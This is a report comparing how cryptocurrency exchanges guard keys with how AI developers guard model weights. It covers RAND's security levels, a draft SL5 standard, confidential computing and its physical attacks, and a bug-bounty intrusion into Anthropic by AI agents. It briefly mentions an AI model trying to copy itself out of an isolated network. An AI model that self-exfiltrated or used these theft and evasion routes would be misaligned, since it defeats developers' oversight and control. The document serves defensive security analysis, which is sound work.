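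Tampering with individual devices takes more work per victim than exploiting a flaw in a whole product line, since someone has to alter each device and get it to a buyer. It is therefore a smaller threat to most owners than to a custodian, where a single device may control billions of dollars. An attacker who knew where a custodian bought its equipment could alter one delivery. If that delivery contained all the key holders' devices, the attacker might obtain enough keys to move the coins, however many the signing rule required.

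Coldcard owners assumed that their keys were unpredictable, and the Ledger buyers assumed that their devices were still as the manufacturer had built them. Either assumption can be false for years without any visible sign. Binance knew within minutes that something was wrong because money was leaving, but a thief who has worked out an offline key can watch the address on the public blockchain and wait until it holds more before taking anything.

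## Which safeguards would have stopped or limited these thefts?

Most of these thieves obtained valid signatures, so the most useful safeguards restrict what a valid signature can do. An exchange can have people check each transaction, program the signing device to refuse some transactions, or put rules in the blockchain program that holds the coins. Of these, only the blockchain rules still restrict a thief who has copied a key, because he can sign on his own computer and bypass the exchange's staff and devices.

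### Checking what the device is about to sign

Bybit's executives checked the transfer on a single website, which thieves controlled. Deloitte Tohmatsu thinks that a check on an independent device, among other measures, should have been in place. In this check, an employee enters the intended transfer into a second system, built by a different supplier and running on separate computers. That system decodes the raw data being sent to the hardware wallets and compares the result with the intended transfer. At Bybit, it would have found a payment of zero ether and a delegate call to an unknown contract instead of the ordinary payment the executives wanted.

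The second system has to examine the same data that the device signs. Radiant's developers simulated their transactions beforehand and saw nothing wrong, because the malware sent different ones to their hardware wallets. To detect such a swap, the second system can calculate the transaction's fingerprint, which the signers compare with the one on the device's screen. Experts quoted by Deloitte Tohmatsu thought Bybit's signers could have noticed an unusual fingerprint, but that seems optimistic because every transaction has a new one.

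In the earlier example of a 3-of-5 wallet, a thief had a 2% chance of taking over the shared signing interface, which brought the total risk of theft to 2.1%. If he also has to take over a second system, with an independent 2% chance of success, the total becomes

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.9996 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16%, and most of what remains is the risk to the keys. The improvement disappears if both systems get their data from the same supplier.

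Checking a transaction can be worthwhile even after it is signed. The trading service SwissBorg lost about $42 million in September 2025 after someone altered the software of its supplier Kiln so that it attached a malicious transaction to a genuine one. SwissBorg signed on 31 August, but the thief did not use the resulting permissions until 8 September. Anyone who decoded the signed transaction during those eight days could have discovered the problem.

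Signers could also check transactions more easily if their devices displayed them in plain words. In May 2026, 15 months after the Bybit theft, the Ethereum Foundation and several wallet developers announced a system called Clear Signing that does this. The developer of a contract writes a file that explains how to translate the contract's instructions, and a public registry distributes the file to wallets. In Deloitte Tohmatsu's example, the wallet shows an instruction to swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 wrapped ether instead of a string of several hundred characters.

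The translation is only as reliable as the file. A thief could write a misleading file for his own contract or tamper with the registry, so the system also lets independent reviewers vouch for files. The Bybit thieves' contract was three days old and probably would have had no reviewed file. A device that refused to sign without a reviewed file would have stopped the theft, but one that showed the raw string instead would have given the executives no more information than they had.

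### Destination lists and rules inside the signer

A cold wallet seldom needs to pay anyone except its owner's other wallets. Trail of Bits therefore advises exchanges not to keep coins in contracts that can carry out any instruction. Its example contract has a function that can only send coins to a hot wallet. The function works only if the operating key holders have signed, the destination is on a list of permitted addresses, the amount is within a limit and a waiting period has passed.

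Two groups of key holders share control. In the company's example, two of three operating key holders can send coins to listed addresses, while four of seven others can change the list and the limits but can't send anything. A thief who deceives the operating group can only move coins to the exchange's own hot wallet, which he would then have to break into. With this design, Bybit's contract would have had no function for the thieves' instruction to call.

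Trail of Bits says that the delay and the rate limit cap the loss even if a thief controls both groups. This holds only if rule changes are also delayed and somebody cancels the thief's changes in time. Otherwise he can add his own address, raise the limit and take the rest.

A list of approved destinations does little for a hot wallet, because customers choose where their withdrawals go. Other rules can help if the signer enforces them. If the withdrawal application enforces them instead, an intruder can bypass them by sending requests directly to the signing service. In one arrangement that Porechna describes, the hardware security module that holds the key checks the rules itself. Such a module could limit the running total of withdrawals. It could also allow only ordinary payments, which would have blocked the 50 delegations at Binance.

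The exchange then has to protect the rules as carefully as the key. In March 2026, an attacker got into the cloud systems of Resolv, which issues a cryptocurrency called USR, and changed the policy on who could use the company's signing key. The attacker used the key to create a large amount of USR, causing a loss of $25 million. Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends that several people approve any change to such a policy.

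Porechna's design adds protection against a thief who steals enough approvers' keys. Each approver also holds shares of a second secret. The approvers use up some of these shares with each operation, and the stolen keys are useless without them. The protection is much weaker if each approver keeps the key and the shares on the same computer.

### Delays and Bitcoin vaults

A timelock delays a transfer after the key holders approve it, which gives the owner time to notice if it is unwanted. Monitoring software compares the pending transfer with the exchange's own records, and if they don't match, someone cancels the transfer. That person's key should not be able to send coins, so that a thief who steals it can delay transfers but can't take anything.

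A withdrawal delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the problem and react. Ronin's staff didn't notice their losses for six days, so a 24-hour delay without an alarm would only have postponed the theft by a day.

Ethereum contracts can enforce these delays directly. Bitcoin's rules are more restrictive, and *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to work within them. Before depositing coins in a vault, the custodian's devices create a one-time key and use it to sign two transactions. The first starts a withdrawal by moving the coins to an address from which the everyday wallet can spend them only after a delay. The second can send the coins from that address to a recovery wallet immediately. The devices then delete the one-time key, so nobody can sign any other transaction for the coins in the vault.

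To withdraw, the custodian publishes the first transaction and waits. The countdown begins only then, so a thief can't let it run out in secret. A set of computers called a watchtower monitors the Bitcoin network and publishes the second transaction if it detects a withdrawal the custodian didn't order. The custodian keeps the keys to the recovery wallet in several distant places, on devices that are never connected to a network.

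A thief who steals the signed transactions can therefore start a withdrawal but cannot choose where the coins go. To take the coins, he can steal the everyday wallet's keys, wait for the custodian to make a genuine withdrawal and move the coins when the delay ends. Swambo and colleagues limit this loss by dividing the coins among many vaults and opening them at a limited rate. If $1 billion is in 100 equal vaults and the custodian opens one at a time, this thief gets $10 million before the custodian has reason to send the rest to the recovery wallet.

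The design works only if the one-time key is really deleted. If the vault's address requires signatures from all the devices, it is enough for one of them to delete its key. The watchtower also has to be working, and the recovery transaction has to enter the ledger before the delay ends, which may require a high fee when the network is busy.

Deleting keys also carries a risk, because coins later sent to a used vault address are lost forever. Swambo and colleagues avoid this by having customers send coins to the everyday wallet, and only the custodian moves coins from there into the vault.

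Their paper presents and analyzes a design but does not report a trial. In 2020 no company in the industry used such vaults, and nobody sold the hardware needed to delete the keys. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022) develops the idea into a complete system called Ajolote and analyzes its risks from setup to recovery. Swambo considered deleted keys most practical for people who hold their own coins. A change to Bitcoin's rules could enforce the same restrictions without deleting keys, but such changes are hard to get accepted.

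To get more protection from multisignature, an owner has to require more signatures, which increases the risk of a lockout. A vault owner can lengthen the delay instead. Neither paper is much help for a hot wallet, which has to pay customers without waiting.

### Working through a rate limit

A rate limit restricts how much can leave a wallet in a given time. Trail of Bits recommends a version that works like a bucket that fills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity. Each transfer removes its amount from the bucket, and the wallet rejects any transfer larger than what the bucket contains. The owner can make one large transfer after a quiet period but can't keep making them.

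Suppose that the $10 billion exchange from the earlier example limits transfers out of its cold wallet. The bucket has a capacity of $150 million and refills by $100 million a day. A thief who gains control when it is full takes $150 million at once, and then takes each refill as it arrives. The most he can get is

capacity + refill per day × days until someone stops him

If the exchange stops the thief after six hours, it loses up to $175 million (the initial $150 million plus a quarter of the $100 million daily refill). If it takes six days, as it did at Ronin, it loses up to $750 million. Without the limit, he could take the whole cold wallet, about $9.7 billion. Splitting the theft into small payments doesn't help him, because they all draw on the same bucket.

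The limit would hardly inconvenience customers. Over three days, the cold wallet could add up to $450 million to the $268 million already in the hot wallet. The total of $718 million is well above the $464 million the exchange would need if withdrawals were perfectly correlated. But a contract of this kind applies a separate limit to each coin. If four coins each had a limit of this size, the six-hour loss could reach $700 million.

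A limit on amounts can miss the most dangerous transactions. The transaction that Bybit's executives signed moved no ether, and the delegations at Binance moved no coins. Both gave the thieves a program that could later empty the wallet, so an exchange also has to restrict the kinds of transaction its wallet accepts.

Rate limits are also poor at stopping slow thefts. The main Mt. Gox thief took an average of about 1,000 bitcoins a day for 21 months, and a limit high enough for the exchange's customers would probably have allowed this.

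Choosing a limit is harder for a hot wallet. Suppose Binance's signer had enforced a withdrawal allowance of $500 million that refilled at a rate of $1 billion a day. The hackers could have taken about $514 million in 20 minutes, 8% of what they actually took. But when Binance reopened, its customers withdrew over $4.6 billion in about a day, and the same allowance would have let out only $1.5 billion. Staff would have had to raise the limit by hand or make most customers wait.

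### Percentages or fixed caps

Japan and South Korea limit hot wallets to a percentage of customers' coins, but a large exchange can still lose a lot under such a limit. Binance lost less than 4% of its assets in the largest theft on record. Under Japan's 5% limit, an exchange with $171 billion could keep more than $8.5 billion online.

A larger exchange has more withdrawals to pay, which is the argument for setting the reserve as a percentage of assets, but on ordinary days the reserve it needs grows more slowly than its holdings. If customers act independently, the variation in their total withdrawals grows with the square root of the number of customers. An exchange with $171 billion is about 17 times the size of the one in the example, so it needs only about four times the reserve, or $1.1 billion (0.65% of its assets). During a run, customers don't act independently, and demand rises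 almost in proportion to the exchange's size.

A fixed cap limits the hot wallet to a set amount of money, and software sends any surplus to cold storage. Trail of Bits suggests that exchanges consider how much they could afford to reimburse when they set rate limits, and the same test would work for a cap. Binance promised to cover its losses from an emergency fund and its own money, but few exchanges could cover a loss of $6 billion.

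A cap on the hot wallet would have made the withdrawals after the theft harder to pay. In roughly the first day, customers withdrew $3.64 billion more than they deposited. With a $1 billion cap and a full hot wallet at the start, Binance would have needed three refills from cold storage. It would have needed a fourth by 2 November, when IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) put net withdrawals at $4.72 billion. Key holders would have had to approve these transfers in a hurry, while an intruder might still have been inside the company.

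For the largest exchanges, a fixed cap on hot wallets is still a better way to limit theft than a percentage of assets, because under a percentage the possible loss grows with the business. A percentage could work well enough for smaller exchanges. Neither limit protects a cold wallet. For those, Deloitte Tohmatsu suggests limiting how much any one address can hold. If Bybit had divided its ether equally among ten wallets, one false transaction would have cost it about $144 million. But each wallet would have needed a separate interface, or the thieves could have waited for the next transfer and stolen from another wallet.

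### Switching off the signer

A kill switch disconnects the signing keys from the systems that can request signatures. It can be as simple as a relay that cuts power to the signer, provided nobody can restore the power remotely. Staff also need authority to use it before they know what is wrong. Binance had to work out a procedure during the theft. At the hackers' average pace, acting ten minutes sooner could have saved about $1.6 billion.

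An automatic switch would have been faster. If an alarm as quick as Blockaid's had cut off the signer, it could have saved any funds still in Binance's other hot wallets.

A switch that made Binance 14's key completely unusable would not have stopped the program that the delegation had installed on that wallet. Binance needed the key to cancel the delegation, so the switch would have left the hackers in control. An exchange needs a separate, manual way to use the key in an emergency.

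There is some evidence that emergency switches work. In April 2026, attackers used a forged message to create unbacked tokens of Kelp DAO, a service whose tokens represent ether, causing a loss of $293 million. Key holders then used an emergency multisignature wallet to freeze the service's bridge, which Kelp said prevented the loss of another $200 million.

Companies that issue coins can sometimes freeze them too. The issuers of USDT and USDC froze about $2.4 billion of the Binance money within two hours, according to FintecDaily. The next day, Donnelly put the frozen total at $2.84 billion and said another $3.33 billion was in coins that nobody can freeze. An exchange cannot rely on freezes to protect its bitcoin or ether.

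### The safeguards set against six thefts

The table is an analysis based on the accounts of the thefts, not a finding by any of the investigators. It assumes that the owner added one safeguard at a time, that it worked as intended, and that today's technology was available. It also assumes, as Binance stated, that the hackers misused its signing service without copying the keys.

| Safeguard | Mt. Gox | Coincheck | Ronin | Bybit | Binance | Coldcard | Reason |
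|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | No effect | No effect | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | No effect | It works if the thief needs the owner's systems to sign. Ronin's fifth validator could have refused withdrawals that no player had requested. |
| Readable display | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | Only the Bybit theft depended on people misreading a transaction. |
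| Destination list | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | Hot wallets and bridges have to pay addresses that customers choose. |
| Rules inside the signer | Limited | Limited | Limited | Prevented | Limited | No effect | Thieves could not have copied keys from a sealed signer and would have had to stay within its rules. |
| Timelock with monitoring | No effect | No effect | Prevented | Prevented | Limited | Limited | Contracts could have enforced it at Ronin and Bybit. Binance could have delayed only large payments, and Coldcard owners would have needed vaults. |
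| Rate limit | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited | No effect | The thieves at Mt. Gox and Coincheck had the keys, and no contract or signer restricted them. |
| Cap on the hot wallet | No effect | Limited | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect | Mt. Gox's staff kept refilling the wallet. The Bybit and Coldcard keys were offline. |
| Kill switch | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | Only Binance noticed while its own service was still signing. |

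Some of these entries are debatable. The independent check at Binance would have failed if the hackers could also have forged matching customer requests. The readable display at Bybit would not have helped if the three executives had signed without reading it.

Any one of five safeguards could have prevented the Bybit theft, because a cold wallet has so few legitimate uses that an improper one is easy to define. Most of these safeguards could only have reduced the loss at Binance, because its hot wallets pay huge numbers of strangers and a false withdrawal can look just like a real one.

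These safeguards would have done little for Mt. Gox, which needed to compare its books with the blockchain and replace its stolen keys. Coldcard owners needed unpredictable keys. A vault would have helped them only if its recovery keys came from a different kind of device.

### What the safeguards cost

Customers would notice the delays most. A false alarm can hold up a genuine payment, and restarting withdrawals after a real one takes time. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 6 November, eight days after the Binance theft, the exchange had still not restored withdrawals of six coins, including Litecoin, and was aiming to do so by 13 November.

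These safeguards also require more staff. Trail of Bits' two groups would have ten key holders if nobody belonged to both, whereas three executives approved the Bybit transfer. A timelock helps little if nobody is awake to cancel a transfer, and keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks.

New code may be the most serious drawback, because a mistake in a wallet contract can lose everything in the wallet without anyone stealing a key. Trail of Bits, which sells security reviews, acknowledges this risk and recommends simple, well-tested contracts. More complicated contracts have failed. The lending service Euler lost $197 million in 2023 through a flaw in a function for donating collateral, and the trading service Balancer lost $121 million in 2025 through rounding errors.

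TRM Labs figures cited by Deloitte Tohmatsu suggest that attacks on keys, wallets and other infrastructure do more damage than attacks on faulty code. In 2025, 52 thefts through faulty code took $350 million, while 45 attacks on infrastructure took $2.2 billion. Bybit accounts for about two-thirds of the infrastructure losses. The comparison is also weak evidence of how safe exchanges would be if they moved their reserves into new contracts, since thieves would then have more reason to look for flaws in them.

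### Japan looks beyond the keys

Japan's Financial Services Agency already required exchanges to keep nearly all customers' coins offline. In April 2026 it published a policy for strengthening exchanges' cybersecurity more broadly. Deloitte Tohmatsu pursued that aim in a June study for the agency, calling for controls that "extend beyond the management of signing keys". The study does not represent the agency's official view, but it was meant to help revise the agency's guidelines for supervising exchanges.

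Many of the controls it recommends are not new. The Japanese industry association's rules already told exchanges to spread coins among wallets, set maximum transfers according to risk and verify the contents of signed transactions. Deloitte Tohmatsu found that existing guidelines covered the main weaknesses, but that exchanges needed to work out in more detail how to apply them to their own systems.

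The study particularly emphasizes suppliers. A database of cryptocurrency thefts listed only 17 that came through third parties from January 2023 to January 2026, but the five largest cost about $1.57 billion, nearly all of it at Bybit. The study recommends that exchanges examine how a wallet supplier controls changes to its software, even if the supplier never holds a key, and that they prepare for the supplier's failure with their own limits, extra approvals and automatic suspension.

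## How are stored model weights protected today?

RAND's 2024 report recommends safeguards for model weights that resemble those of a careful cryptocurrency exchange: few copies, several approvals for each release, and outgoing connections too slow for a large file. Its security levels are a voluntary guide for judging defences. A draft standard from 2026 gives more detail about the highest level. Developers' actual practices are harder to establish because they keep many details of their security private.

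### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public.

Four of the attack categories cover familiar kinds of hacking. Attackers can run their own code on a developer's machines, steal an employee's credentials, break the system that controls access, or bypass it, for instance by finding a second, less secure copy of the weights. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. The other four are reaching a disconnected network or eavesdropping on equipment, breaking into the building, compromising a supplier, and recruiting or threatening staff.

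Taking a checkpoint offline makes ordinary hacking much harder, and nobody can distill a model that isn't running. It gives less protection against suppliers, staff and burglars. Determined states can also get into disconnected networks. RAND cites a news report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant at Natanz, where he delivered the worm by USB.

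The experts rated how feasible each attack method was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but not for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about eavesdropping, break-ins, suppliers and spies, which are the main threats to an offline store.

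### Storage, copies and access from SL3 to SL5

At SL2, a developer keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, but researchers may still copy them between servers. RAND recommends much tighter control from SL3 upwards. The table gives its main storage recommendations. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Question | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | In a few centrally managed locations, on machines that do not run less secure software | On physically separate equipment with a few controlled connections | On a completely isolated network, or in sealed devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights |
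| Who can make a copy? | At most 20 people, and several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | As at SL3, and each copy needs its own protected equipment | As at SL4, and a copy can leave the isolated network only inside a sealed device |
| Who can read the weights? | At most 50 people, on an isolated computer or network | As at SL3, with no phones, laptops or USB sticks near the equipment | As at SL4, and nobody works with the system alone |
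| How much data can leave? | From servers where researchers run their own code, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size a year | Over all network connections together, for example, 5% of the weights' size a year, enforced by hardware | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network in any form |

The main change at SL3 is that most staff can use the weights without being able to read them. A researcher who wants to train a model further sends data through a program that returns results but not weights. The security team has to check that nobody can misuse the program. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time would let an employee copy them all by calling it repeatedly.

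Researchers who need to run their own code can use a server that limits how much data can leave it, or work without an output limit in a room that no storage device can leave. On the server, 50 people each using RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month would together take out the equivalent of 5% of a one-terabyte model, far more than the 1% in RAND's example. In 2024, many common research tools met none of these conditions because they gave users full access to the weights.

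At SL4, RAND's recommendations no longer rely on ordinary software or general-purpose machines at the most critical points. Requests to the model pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The developer also tests the isolation by placing software beside the weights and having it try to copy itself and contact the internet.

SL4 includes a delay similar to the exchanges' timelock. A change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait, for example, at least 24 hours before it takes effect, and during that time several other people can see and block it. Without this delay, an intruder who took over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change on one and approve it on the other overnight. The attacker at Resolv exploited a similar weakness by changing the rules for using the company's signing key.

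At SL5, small amounts of data can leave the isolated network on storage media, but only rarely and after several people have reviewed the data. RAND recommends media that are easy to destroy and can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, so an employee who smuggled out one disk would have only a small part of the model.

The sealed devices would be hardware security modules large enough to run an entire model. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example, but it considered this approach far more robust than its other recommendations because even a group of dishonest employees could not copy the weights out of such a device. The employees could still misuse the model by sending it permitted requests, much as the Binance hackers misused the signing service.

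RAND would also allow no way to recover a lost key at SL5, so staff who lost the only key to an encrypted checkpoint would lose the checkpoint too. Takei and Shudo, by contrast, advise custodians to keep duplicate shares of each key in different buildings. A developer could reduce the risk by encrypting a second copy of the checkpoint with a different key, but it would then have two copies to guard.

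The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about two of the most important measures. Some thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought they would obstruct legitimate work without stopping thieves. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. But the versions for AI chips available in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

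### The draft standard for SL5

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives a more detailed plan for an isolated network. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The first draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

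The plan has an outer network and, inside it, smaller areas called Weight Enclaves. The outer network is not connected to the internet. Researchers do most of their work there, including experiments that AI models design and run. The enclaves hold only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training or running a model. Staff cannot write and try out code in an enclave, so they have to test and sign each program before it enters.

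All of this equipment is in windowless rooms modelled on those the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Wireless devices are banned, and the entrances have double doors that stop one person from following another inside. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

At least two people, including a specially vetted custodian, must also approve important operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic secret, much as cryptocurrency custodians split a private key. The rule specifies who must approve an operation but not how they should check that the system will carry out the operation shown on their screens. Bybit had three approvers and lost coins because this check failed.

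Each enclave has a hardware limit on outgoing data, which should make theft impractically slow even if nobody notices the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify an exact figure, since it depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. To stay within the limit, an enclave can send out a model's final answer without the much longer reasoning that led to it.

The limit would also block legitimate transfers of whole checkpoints. Enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, so staff have to carry large files between them on encrypted physical media. Moving a complete model on a disk bypasses the egress limit, so the model's security depends on the encryption, the approvals and the people carrying the disk. The rule on transfers requires only "appropriate physical safeguards" during the journey.

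More detailed rules may follow. The draft adds to a US government catalogue of security controls but does not yet have sections for the catalogue's parts on media protection and contingency planning, which cover disks and backups. Thiergart and colleagues plan to incorporate most of the existing controls for high-security systems later.

The architecture has no separate offline store for checkpoints not in use. They would presumably stay in an enclave, which is somewhere between an exchange's warm and cold wallets because its machines are cut off from the internet but are running and can read the weights. An intruder who took control of an enclave might therefore reach retired models as well as current ones. The draft allows several enclaves, so a developer could reserve one for storage, but the architecture does not require this.

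Two technical problems could delay the plan. First, the outer network, which can extend across several cities, may not be secure enough. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect its links, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would keep out the most capable states. Second, they find current AI chips inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and manufacturers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

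The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the network as another kind of insider. Many of the defences against spies would also work against such a model, but this version has no measures designed specifically for it.

### What developers have promised

The task force thanks security officials from several AI companies for their help, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. This shows that the companies are interested in SL5, but not that they follow the draft. The acknowledgments state that the people named do not necessarily endorse all of it.

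Nevo, the lead researcher of the 2024 report, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies had no plans to secure their systems robustly. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

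SL2 is a low target for such a model because it is not designed to stop employees or organised criminals. According to RAND, employees are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

These 2025 commitments describe what the companies promised, not what they had in place. Google DeepMind may have exceeded SL2, and OpenAI may have had strong controls that it did not list. Nevo was also arguing for a large government programme and so had a reason to emphasise the shortcomings. But an outsider cannot count measures that a company has neither promised nor disclosed, so the commitments do not show which level either company meets.

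There is better evidence that nobody had reached the top level. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of the most advanced models while defending them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Many of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought that organisations in and outside the AI industry had already adopted many of the measures recommended for the lower levels.

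Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies might spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm that a stolen model could cause, and it may fall behind its competitors if it alone accepts the cost and delay of stronger security. Cryptocurrency exchanges compete too, but an exchange that loses its customers' coins usually has to repay them or close, so it has a stronger financial reason to prevent theft than an AI company does.

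The essay proposes that the US government build small secure facilities that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these facilities could also take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to leave under ordinary protection. Full-scale SL5 data centres would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for secure facilities that run models. It divides each facility into zones and uses data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. The design is meant to protect models while they run, which an offline vault cannot do.

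### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached sales, human resources and IT systems but not model weights (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage, gives Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts of a breach of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, and sells AI security tools to companies and the government. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Cathedral's agents exploited weaknesses in other companies' business software that Anthropic used for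 sales and administration, and gained access to meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced AI models.

Cathedral described the result as a wake-up call for American companies. It argued in a draft of its report that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger the infrastructure of even the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its systems, but said Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out part of the effort. Anthropic said the researchers saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with its models, code for its AI systems or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some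 of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimised its access to data. Both companies had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to defend. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that many companies have trouble controlling outside software that connects to their systems, but that Anthropic could have done better.

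His criticism also matters for the security levels, because at SL3 RAND recommends that every supplier with access to a developer's sensitive material be as secure as the developer. The business software that Cathedral exploited apparently did not meet this standard, although one weak supplier does not show how well Anthropic protects its weights.

The intrusion is consistent with good separation between the business systems and the weights, but it was a weak test. Cathedral says its researchers limited what they accessed, and there is no public evidence that they looked for a route to the weights. The Binance theft was a harder test of separation because the hackers had a motive to take whatever they could reach.

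A real thief might also have used the business systems as a starting point, learning from internal chats and staff records who works with the weights, which tools they use and whom they trust. Such details probably helped the Binance hackers choose whom to approach. Cathedral's access ended within a day after Anthropic's monitoring detected it, so the incident cannot show what a patient attacker could have done with the same information over several months.

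## Where does the comparison between coins and weights fail?

An exchange can keep 97% of its coins offline and pay withdrawals from the other 3%. A developer can't keep most of a model offline while serving users, because the machines that answer them need the full set of weights in memory. A thief who breaks into those machines can take the whole model, no matter how many checkpoints the developer keeps offline.

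Suppose a developer has 50 checkpoints and serves one of them. It keeps 98% of its files offline, about the same share as a careful exchange keeps of its coins, but the file left online is probably the one thieves want most. A checkpoint from the last days of a training run is also almost the same model as the finished one, so keeping it offline achieves little once the finished model is being served.

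A model in service is also in many places at once. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how developers copy a finished checkpoint to many machines, often rented ones in other companies' data centres. The copies stay in the machines' memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs.

The nearest equivalent to a small hot wallet would be serving a weaker model and keeping the strongest one offline. This would limit what a thief could take from the servers, but the developer would earn nothing from its best model.

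A vault is much less useful than a cold wallet for a model in service, but it may be more useful for a model that nobody is using. It can protect the whole of a model that the developer has retired or decided not to release, and it can stay shut for months. An exchange, by contrast, gives thieves a chance to interfere each time it refills its hot wallet.

### Weights have to leave the vault to be of use

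A sealed device can sign a payment without the private key leaving it. But to use a checkpoint, the developer has to copy it onto machines with AI chips, and whoever controls those machines may be able to copy it again. Approving a release request is therefore more like handing over a private key than signing one payment.

Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this. But it was not yet practical for running large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

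Confidential computing is the practical substitute for cold storage. The developer sends encrypted weights to the machine. When the machine starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result, called an attestation. The developer's key server checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version. The machine then decrypts the weights in a protected area of memory that even its operating system can't read.

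This protection now causes little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same server with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection slowed running a model by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30–40%. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have reason to welcome a low figure. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance and a single protected area spanning 72 of the company's newest AI chips. Jain and colleagues cite older estimates of a 10–20% delay and write that most models run without the protection.

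Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test security. Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), published before any cloud company offered the chips in this mode, reports that they do. Jain and colleagues write that the chips only control who may read the memory, because encrypting it would slow down every calculation. If so, someone who attached a probe to the memory could read the weights. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory in a secret order, which makes a stolen memory dump harder to reassemble but doesn't help against an intruder who controls the server's operating system.

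The evidence of a weakness is clearer for the server around the chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that records the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's processors encrypt the same data into the same code each time, so the researchers could compile a dictionary of codes and use it to recover a key used to certify attestations. They could then forge attestations for machines with no protection and present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. A key server that accepted such an attestation would send the decryption key to the thief.

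Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this kind were outside the scope of its protections. AMD, the other main maker of server processors, took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards protected processors that give up resistance to physical attack for speed. The hardware security modules that guard private keys are built to resist physical attack.

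Confidential computing can bring weights fairly close to the security of a key in a sealed device when the intruder is remote, but not when the intruder can open the server. It also does not stop an intruder from sending requests to the model.

A vault is less useful for weights than a cold wallet is for coins, because its protection ends when the checkpoint leaves. It can still help protect a model in service by giving its backups a safer place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection around a running model.

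### A copied model does not go missing

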